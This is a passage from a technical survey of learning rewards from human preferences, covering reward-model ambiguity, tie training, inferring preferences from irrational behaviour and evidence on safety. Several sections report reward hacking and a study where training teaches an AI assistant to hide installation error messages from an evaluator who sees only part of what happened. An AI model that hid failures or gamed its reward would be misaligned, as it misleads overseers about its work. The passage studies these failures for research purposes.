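Bou and colleagues attribute this improvement to reduced ambiguity. But training used only the average of the distribution, so a narrower distribution can't have helped directly, and the later rewards were also learned from more data. Their main measure of ambiguity, the log-determinant, sums the logarithms of all the weights' variances. This sum can fall a long way while one weight stays as uncertain as it was at the start, as the lift penalty $v$ does when every route includes one lift ride.

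In another comparison, updating in five rounds instead of one lowered this measure from −196 to −897, although accuracy also fell from 76 to 75 per cent. Batching doesn't affect exact Bayesian updating, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation.

### What comparisons leave open

As with the lift rides, comparisons can't reveal a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives, but here the ambiguity is harmless because the bonus also cancels in the formula for the policy. Ambiguity about answers unlike any in the comparisons matters more. For example, two reward models may agree on answers of 100 to 300 words but disagree on answers of 2,000 words. A test set of ordinary answers wouldn't show the disagreement, but a language model in training will move towards long answers if its reward model happens to score them highly.

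Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on the same data could perform similarly on familiar examples but diverge during optimisation, so that training a language model on one didn't improve its score on another. Combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem, especially when each had gone through separate initial training on text, but it didn't eliminate reward hacking because all the models shared some errors.

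An ensemble is in effect a small sample of the reward functions that fit the data. Even a cautious rule that uses only the lowest score fails if all the members overrate the same bad answer. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, has mostly reduced the computation ensembles need or made them more diverse, for example by averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions.

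The penalty in the third stage gives some protection. If the reference model is a million times less likely to write a strange answer than a normal one, the strange answer needs a reward lead of about 14β to become equally likely, which is only 1.4 at β = 0.1.

Comparisons also don't show how much better one option is than another, as in the example of the hot, lukewarm and spilled coffee. Suppose a model can either guess quickly or check its work, but can't tell beforehand which questions are hard.

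| Type of question | Share of questions | Value of guessing | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Two thirds | 10 | 8 |
| Hard | One third | 0 | 8 |

Guessing wins two thirds of the comparisons but is worth 6.7 on average, while checking is always worth 8. A reward model that learns only which strategy wins more often will favour guessing, even with unlimited error-free comparisons. Elections have the same problem when a majority with a slight preference outvotes a minority with a strong one. Numerical scores would show that checking is better. This may be one reason tasks with checkable answers have done more than comparisons to teach models to go back and correct their reasoning.

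### Training on ties

Reward models often learn features that accompany good answers without making them good, such as length or an agreeable tone. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) that this can happen even with unlimited comparisons that correctly reflect quality. They assume that the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes its preferences only slightly. Core features determine an answer's value, and the rest are spurious.

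A spurious feature, such as answer length, can gain weight in two ways. If the preferred answers are longer on average, the first training step raises the weight on length. Length can also gain weight if it correlates with differences in quality, because it then takes over some of quality's predictive power. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) separately proves, for recommender systems, that DPO increases the weight on a feature that is more common among the preferred options.

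The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that unlimited noisy comparisons can reveal nearly the whole reward. If people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the core features, the two effects cancel exactly. They generally don't cancel when people's choices follow another pattern, such as always choosing the better answer however small its advantage.

The proposed remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers and label either one as the winner at random. Suppose two answers about the coffee stain are equally good, but one is much longer, and the model's implicit reward is 2 points higher for the long one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the long answer an 88 per cent chance of winning. A label in favour of the long answer raises the weight on length in proportion to 0.12, while the opposite label lowers it in proportion to 0.88. With random labels, the weight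 falls on average until both answers have the same implicit reward. The quality weights don't change, because the answers don't differ in quality.

The size of the effect depends on how much the tied answers differ. In the simplest case, where length is the only feature and preferences are weak, the learned weight is proportional to the average difference in length (preferred minus rejected) divided by the average squared difference. Ties with random labels add nothing to the first average but add to the second. If ties make up 30 per cent of the data and differ in length as much as the other pairs, the weight falls to 70 per cent of its value without ties. If they differ twice as much, it falls to 37 per cent.

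Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, spurious details such as the street number and the building's age correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training data | Accuracy with the correlations kept | Removed | Reversed |
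|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties had more training data, but that probably doesn't explain the gain. In a test with a smaller neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25 per cent as the number of strict preferences rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent at 32,000 pairs.

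A tie changes nothing if the model already rates both answers equally, and a few ties even increase the model's reliance on spurious features, because training adjusts the other weights at the same time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks the ties on which the model's implicit rewards for the two answers differ most. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, this raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 92.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for ties picked at random. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent.

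Other methods use ties differently. *TODO* (2024) adds "tie" as a third possible outcome in the preference model, whereas tie training leaves the training objective unchanged. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the response in the favoured style as the worse one in every tie, and weights these labels to exactly cancel the average bias at the start of training. This doesn't remove the bias that comes from the correlation between style and content.

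All the experiments on tie training used wholly or partly artificial data, in which the researchers knew which features were spurious. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. If that person overrates long answers, some of the supposed ties will pair a good short answer with a worse long one, and training on them will teach the model to accept length in place of quality.

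A DPO model trained to treat two answers as perfectly tied chooses between them in the same proportions as the reference model. This is because the implicit reward in DPO is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt have equal rewards only when $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for both. If the reference model writes the long answer four times as often as the short one, so will the model trained on ties. To change that ratio, a developer would have to change the written examples or add comparisons in which the short answer wins. Too many of those comparisons could make the model avoid long answers even when they are better.

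## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

Nearly every method so far relies on a formula linking what people want to what they do or say. The formula usually describes people as acting optimally or making only random mistakes. But real mistakes often follow a pattern, as when people put things off or misjudge risks. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could infer without assuming any such formula.

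A reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ can together explain a person's behaviour. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ explains a person with policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For example, at least three pairs explain a person who leaves a hallway by door A every morning unless it sticks, in which case they use door B.

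| Planner | Rewards for A, B and C | Person's choice when A works | Person's choice when A sticks | Door that would serve this person best when A sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best door | 10, 5, −100 | A | B | B |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst door | −10, −5, 100 | A | B | C |
| Habit: ignores the rewards | 0, 0, 0 | A | B | Either |

If a robot believes the anti-rational explanation, it opens door C, even though it has seen the person choose B. If the person is rational, the robot's regret is 105.

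For every pair $(p, R)$ of a planner and a reward function, a pair with the opposite reward function predicts the same behaviour in every environment. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. Watching the person in several environments helped earlier only because the observer could assume the person behaved sensibly in each one.

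Without limits on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly what the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares reward functions that predict the same human behavior to scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the relative odds of such theories, but either one works for prediction. The choice between two such reward functions matters for a robot meant to help people, because the two call for opposite actions.

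### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, and this takes only a short instruction. No pair that explains the person can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
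2. The habit explanation consists of the policy and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. Turning the true pair into its twin takes only two minus signs, so the twin is hardly more complex than the truth.

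A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the exact opposite of what the person wants. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Including the program's running time in the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the habit explanation, citing how detailed human biases are. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect. This is plausible, but the problem of the twin exists whether or not the conjecture is true.

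### Do comparisons help?

Suppose someone asks the person in the hallway whether they would rather use door B or C, and they say B. The person could be rational and B the better door, or anti-rational and B the worse one. The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend only on β times the difference in return, so they stay the same if β and all the returns change sign. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't distinguish a person with reward $R$ and a positive β from one with reward $-R$ and a negative β. The earlier results on what comparisons reveal all depend on the assumption that β is positive, which means that people usually mean what they say and know what they are judging.

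A weak form of this assumption is enough to exclude the twin, which is the exact opposite of the true reward. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, about 57 answers will typically turn even odds into odds of 99 to 1. But many other errors remain possible. For example, someone could be right about most questions but consistently wrong about those that involve rare dangers.

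Comparisons also let the analyst assume different planners for acting and answering. Suppose a person takes the lift every day but says they would rather take the stairs. If the answer is sincere, it reveals the reward, and the lift rides reveal a weakness of will. If the person only said what they thought they ought to say, the lift rides are better evidence of the reward. The person's behavior and answer alone don't show which is the case. The analyst can't safely assume sincerity either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites research in which people changed their answers because they expected an AI system to learn from them.

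Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

An observer might be able to tell reward functions apart by looking at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think that his are. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence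 and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. However, this works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to find out when the procedure runs in a human brain.

IRL methods can also use biases that psychologists have already measured. Skalse and Abate list methods that account for people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A known bias can even make the reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a reward of 1 in one direction and 4 in another. A rational person moves away from the hole in either case, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

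Algorithms could also learn the biases from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their method still needs assumptions, such as a planner that is close to noisily rational, and Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

### How much error can inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, so they study whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. They derive exact conditions for when this holds for the standard models of a demonstrator.

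The effect of a wrong model depends on how the reward is used. Suppose the person in the hallway takes door A on 97 per cent of mornings. On 2 per cent they open the dangerous door C by mistake, because its handle is next to A's, and on 1 per cent they take B. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 infers advantages of 0 for A, −3.9 for C and −4.6 for B. The observer correctly infers that A is best, and would do so under any pattern of mistakes that left the best door as the most frequent choice. But the inferred order of B and C is wrong, so a robot using this reward would open the dangerous door if A were stuck.

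Small errors in a model's parameters can also have large effects. Suppose a person who doesn't discount walks past a machine with coffee worth 5 points to reach a fresh pot 20 moves further on. The pot must be worth at least 5 points. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that it is worth at least 14, because $5/0.95^{20}\approx 14$. With a factor of 0.9, the figure is 41. The longer people are willing to wait, the more the conclusion depends on the discount factor the observer assumes.

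In an earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the reward that IRL infers. Other studies they review had similar findings. *Human irrationality* confirmed experimentally that wrong models can cause large errors, although the errors shrank as the models improved. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options the person had could be catastrophic in some cases.

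Comparisons can fail in the same way. In the route example, if a robot treats answers as error-free and misreads a choice of E as a choice of D, it rules out every $w$ below 0.4, including the true one.

### Summed reward or regret?

For comparisons of short clips, the analyst must also decide whether people add up the rewards within each clip or judge it by its regret, as Knox and colleagues propose. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip σ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

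$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the clip that ends before the crash, because the damage hasn't happened yet, while regret favours the escape.

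Their proof that regret identifies the optimal policies is short. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so these clips rank highest once people have compared all possible clips. They show which actions are optimal in each state, which is all a robot needs to act optimally. The proof works with or without noise in the answers, as long as people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time.

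To find out which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The vehicle paid for each move, earned 50 dollars at its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. They measured fit by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model fits better.

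| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability, $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because participants could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can do better than a coin toss on those answers.

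The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the data included an extra round of questions that the researchers added only to help the summed-reward model. Without that round, the summed-reward model did worse than a vehicle that moved at random.

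The regret formula also shows what a robot learns if people judge by regret and its algorithm assumes summed reward. The negative of the regret is

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[R_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)\big]$$

Each term in the sum is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$, at a discount rate of 1, so the algorithm learns a shaped reward that preserves the optimal policies in the original environment. It still can't determine a constant that applies to every move, and if this constant comes out too high, the robot again has no reason to arrive. The shaped reward also depends on the old layout. It subtracts 2 points for a move away from the desk, one for the move and one for having to come back. If somebody opens a short cut behind the robot, the learned reward still subtracts 2 points for the step towards it.

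### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also try to change how people answer, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with a similar delivery game.

- **Showing the numbers.** While they compared clips, 39 people could see each clip's summed reward, 43 could see its regret, and 42 saw neither. Both kinds of information moved answers towards the matching model (p < 0.01). The algorithm also learned better rewards from them at almost every dataset size. This can't work in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the algorithm is trying to learn.
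- **Training.** Groups of ten people learned to calculate summed reward or regret, and a control group learned neither. Both kinds of training changed the answers as intended (p < 0.01). Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones.
- **Rewording the question.** This moved answers towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

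In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Training in regret also had less room to help, since untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in summed reward followed the summed reward model.

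These interventions are supposed to change how people express their wishes without changing the wishes. The researchers could separate the two because they had taught participants the reward. In ordinary use nobody knows the reward, so nobody can tell from the answers alone whether training changed the planner or what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harmful version of this confusion, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product.

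### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A sincere and careful person can still give misleading answers if the recording they judge leaves something out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and compares expected returns under that belief. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages.

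Suppose an attempt to install the software works half the time. A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because it is harder to repair. When the screen shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant did nothing (value 0) and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure (value −6), so they value a blank screen at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True return | Return learned from the answers |
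|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| It failed, and the error stayed visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| It failed, and the assistant hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −1.2 |
| The assistant did nothing | Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

An assistant that never hides errors earns 2.5 points on average under both the true and the learned return. One that hides every error earns 2 points under the true return but 4.4 under the learned return, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to put the probability that a blank screen conceals a failure above five in six. Once the assistant has learned to hide errors, every blank screen conceals one, but the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the recording.

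Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes its results look better than they are. Overjustification is their term for a policy lowering its true return to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the output with long logs. They prove that if the events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that is optimal for the learned return but not for the true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

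If the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and accounts for them, the designer can infer from the answers that a blank screen is worth −1.2, but not what each of its two possible causes is worth. Returns of 0 for doing nothing and −6 for a hidden failure fit the answers, and so do returns of −1.5 and 0. Under the second pair, hiding errors would be the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in some cases and allows arbitrarily high regret in others.

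Here a demonstration could break the tie that the comparisons leave. If a competent person installing the software could hide an error but leaves it visible, then a hidden failure can't be better for them than a visible one, which rules out the value of 0.

In practice, designers don't know exactly what evaluators believe. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose requiring only that a flexible model of beliefs cover the true one. Their proposal to build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model is preliminary.

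### Features that occur together

Even when the evaluator sees everything, the algorithm may be wrong about what they reacted to. Suppose every successful installation in the recordings also produced a long log. A reward for long logs then predicts the evaluator's answers as well as a reward for success does, and an assistant trained on the log reward may print more lines without installing anything successfully.

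*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2023) reports that a learned reward could predict new comparisons with very little error and still produce poor behaviour when a policy optimised it. Irrelevant features, errors in the answers and incomplete observations all made the problem worse. Low error on new comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward is correct if those comparisons contain the same correlations as the training data. The designer needs recordings in which the correlated features vary independently, such as a short log after a success. Tie training applies the same idea to answers of equal quality.

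### People who are still learning

People may also be unsure what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who samples several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An algorithm that treats every early choice as a settled preference will overrate the other genres. In the paper's model, the person's true reward stays fixed while they gradually learn to act on it.

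How much an observer can infer depends on how the person learns. An observer who knows only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero can learn only which action is best. For example, someone who always chooses thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all genres equally. The observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but can't tell from it what to recommend when no thrillers are available.

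The observer can learn more if the person's reward estimates converge on the truth and the person chooses according to the Boltzmann model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple method that infers the rewards from the logarithms of how often the person chose each option. Suppose thrillers are worth 2, comedies 1 and documentaries 0, with β = 1. The person watches ten films of each genre, then chooses as if they knew these values.

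| Films watched | Inferred lead of thrillers over comedies (true value 1) | Inferred lead of thrillers over documentaries (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.91 |

The early choices distort the estimate less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, which is looser when the person rarely chooses some options. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann model poorly describes people with limited abilities, because following it exactly would require perfect estimates of every reward.

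The paper covers only observation, but comparisons have a similar problem. A person who has never opened door C can only guess whether it is better than door B. If the guess is wrong and the robot treats it as error-free when breaking the tie, the robot discards the true reward before the person can find out which door they prefer.

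## Is there evidence that preference tiebreakers make systems safer?

The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from simulations in which a program supplies the preferences instead of a person. Preference comparisons have helped algorithms learn penalties for known dangers and recognise bad behaviour. But some of the clearest gains came from cautious planning or extra data, and a reward function that predicts people's preferences well can still lead to harm.

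### What would count as evidence

A preference tiebreaker makes a system safer if it does at least one of the following:

- it leads to fewer harmful outcomes in situations that the training data didn't cover;
- it gives a limit on the worst possible loss that holds for the person's true reward, and not only for the candidates the algorithm considered;
- it exposes reward hacking before anyone relies on the system.

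A higher average return does not show that a system is safer. Suppose new data saves the coffee robot one move on each of 1,000 trips but causes one extra collision, which loses 500 points. The average return rises by half a point per trip, although the robot has become more dangerous. User satisfaction does not show that a system is safer either, because people may not see the harm, as with the assistant that hid its error messages.

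An experiment to isolate the effect of comparisons would divide people into three groups, with each person spending the same amount of time. One group would give only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and the third both. Researchers would then run the robots in changed environments and count harmful outcomes. They would also have to test every learned reward with both an ordinary planner and a cautious one, because caution can prevent harm regardless of which data the reward was learned from. If harm is rare, they would need many runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 per cent of runs at the usual significance level, they would need about 1,100 independent runs per condition, and runs based on the same person's answers are not independent.

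Ibarz and colleagues tested all three kinds of data on Atari games, but they measured scores in the same games the agents had trained on. Five other studies are more directly relevant to safety, but each leaves out at least one of the three conditions.

### Avoiding harm in new situations

Cautious planning can avoid an unforeseen danger without any comparisons, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, showed. In their method, a designer writes a reward function for a training environment, and the robot treats it only as evidence about the true reward. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the probability that a designer with true weights $w$ writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

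$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, and β is the designer's reliability. The written reward therefore counts only through the behaviour it produces there. One of the paper's approximations turns the problem into ordinary IRL: the robot pretends to have seen β demonstrations of that behaviour and infers the reward from them.

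Suppose the designer of the coffee robot tested it only on bare floor. In a new room, the direct route takes four moves and crosses two tiles of an unfamiliar surface, while a detour around them takes six. The training room had no such tiles, so any reward value for them fits the designer's reward equally well.

| Value of an unfamiliar tile | Return of the direct route | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
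| −10 | −14 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 26 | 4 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 4 |
| Worst of the three | −14 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives straight across. One that prepares for the worst candidate takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grids of dirt, grass and target tiles, plus 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. The cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, and it avoided lava reliably when it had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. It still did well with 50 raw measurements per tile and no feature for lava. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every tile into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which lowered the literal robot's performance, and the sorting made it harder for the cautious robot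 to work out which rewards were still plausible.

Another experiment imitated reward hacking. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but during testing one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, whereas the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

In these tests, which involve no human comparisons, the gain comes from keeping several candidate rewards and planning for the worst of them. This caution can also lose points. If the unfamiliar tiles were worth 10 points each, the coffee robot would give up 22 points on every trip. The robot's caution also depends on which option the programmer treats as worth zero. An action worth zero under every candidate reward looks safe, so the robot takes it unless another action is better under all of them. If the programmer sets the value of the starting position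 to zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there.

A person who compared a crossing with a detour could tell the robot whether its caution was necessary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem. Active inverse reward design later performed better in new environments by asking such questions.

Comparisons can help more with dangers that already appear in the data. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses them to learn which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. The algorithm is given the task reward. A person sorts recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and the algorithm treats each recording as preferable to all those in worse groups. Sorting 180 recordings into three equal groups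 produces 10,800 comparisons.

Such sorting shows that one violation is worse than another, but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin from the difference between two recordings' average rewards per step in the Bradley–Terry model, much as Hüyük and colleagues subtract a threshold. With β = 1 and no margin, a difference of 2 gives the better recording an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. With a margin of 3, the difference has to be 5 for the same chance, so the algorithm pushes the groups' rewards further apart. To set the margins, the person states roughly how the gaps between groups compare.

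In a navigation task with true penalties of 10 and 100 points, sorting alone identified both forbidden regions. The estimated penalties improved considerably once the simulated expert added that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. That improvement came from information that ordinary comparisons don't contain.

The method also had to find the boundary that each of two simulated running robots should not cross, which was 8 units along the track for one and 10 for the other. The baseline was an earlier method that learns from demonstrations.

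| Robot | Mean squared error, demonstrations | Mean squared error, sorted recordings |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 |

Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 8 and 10 units for the baseline and less than half a unit for the new method. The baseline tended to place the boundary near the start of the track. But the two methods received different data. The new one had 100 good and 100 bad recordings, while the baseline had 200 good ones, some of which crossed the boundary. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from having labeled bad examples. The errors also measure only how accurately each method placed the boundary, not how often a robot trained with that boundary would cross it.

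Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, did count violations. They consider a crowd of people who want different things but share the same safety rules. In their model, each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of $K$ for every unsafe step. If a recording has $L$ steps and the personal part is never larger than $M$ per step in either direction, everyone prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one whenever

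$$K>2LM$$

For example, if a journey has 20 steps and personal taste adds or subtracts at most 1 point per step, two journeys can differ by at most 40 points in taste. A penalty of more than 40 points for unsafe journeys then outweighs any difference in taste, and with unlimited data, a single reward learned from the whole crowd also ranks safe journeys above unsafe ones.

However, that reward also reflects the crowd's tastes, and can reflect only the majority's if the majority is large enough. A robot with a new task might stay safe but go where the majority likes to go. Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a range of behaviours that at least some people in the crowd prefer, instead of adding the learned reward to the new task reward. All of these behaviours should be safe, and a second policy chooses among them to earn as much of the new task reward as possible.

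They tested this in six simulated environments with hazards such as forbidden areas and speed limits. The table gives averages, scaled so that an agent that considers only the task has a safety cost of 1 and an agent that knows the true safety rules has a return of 1.

| What the agent uses | Task return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus the crowd's learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
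| Behaviours learned from the crowd, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward from comparisons that concern only safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward and the true safety rules | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the comparisons, because simply adding the crowd's reward lowers the cost to 0.05. Restricting the agent to approved behaviours mainly preserves more of the task return and makes the result less sensitive to how the designer weights the two rewards. The experiment doesn't test an agent that imitates demonstrations or plans cautiously without comparisons.

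The new tasks included goals that the crowd had not judged, but the safety rules stayed the same. The result therefore shows that known safety rules can carry over to new goals, but not that the method can avoid hazards nobody has seen. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the simulated answers, violations increased but task performance hardly changed, so a developer who watched only task performance would miss the problem. In a small language test with one question and three categories of answer, the method reduced the cost from 0.24 to zero, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

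### Bounding losses and exposing reward hacking

One can also use a distribution over rewards to check a policy before deploying it. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) infers such a distribution from ranked recordings. Its method only has to add up each candidate reward along the recordings, while ordinary Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every candidate. With 12 ranked recordings of an Atari game, the method drew 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training for one candidate.

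The researchers compared the two kinds of data in small grid worlds, where both methods are practical. One method received optimal demonstrations, and the other received the same number of random trajectories, ranked by their true return. The table shows the average regret of the resulting policies.

| Number of trajectories | Optimal demonstrations | Ranked random trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.779 |
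| 5 | 0.033 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With ten or more trajectories, ranking random behaviour was as informative as watching perfect behaviour. This is useful when nobody can perform the task well. But equal numbers of trajectories don't mean equal human effort, and the experiment never combined the two kinds of data. It also measured regret in the original environment, not harm in a changed one.

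To check a policy π, the method estimates $\Phi_\pi$, the average total of each feature that the policy collects. It then computes $w\cdot\Phi_\pi$ for every sampled set of weights $w$ and reports the value that 95 per cent of the results exceed. In the shooting game *Beam Rider*, the method used this lower bound to detect a policy that did nothing.

| Player | Average return over the candidates | Lower bound | True game score |
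|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained player | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Best trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Idle player | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The idle player lasts for about 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops the game. It earns an average of only about 0.001 points per step under the candidate reward functions, but over that many steps it gets the highest total in the table. At the lower bound, it loses about 0.016 points per step, which adds up to a very large loss. The idle player therefore ranked best when judged by the comparisons alone, and the problem showed up only when the evaluation allowed for the remaining uncertainty.

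The bound also gave sensible results for human play. One person pretended to play *Beam Rider* by moving and shooting while trying not to hit enemies. This play had a bound of 2.4, compared with 5.8 for good play and 4.5 for a poor but honest attempt.

In two other games, the bound was misleading. In *Breakout*, a player trained on the most probable reward scored 401, although the best recording in the data scored 32. Because the player's behaviour was so unlike the recordings, its lower bound was −370.2, while an idle player that scored nothing had a bound of 1.0. In *Seaquest*, an idle player had both a very high average and a high lower bound. As with ensembles of reward models, using a cautious lower bound doesn't help when the candidate rewards share an error.

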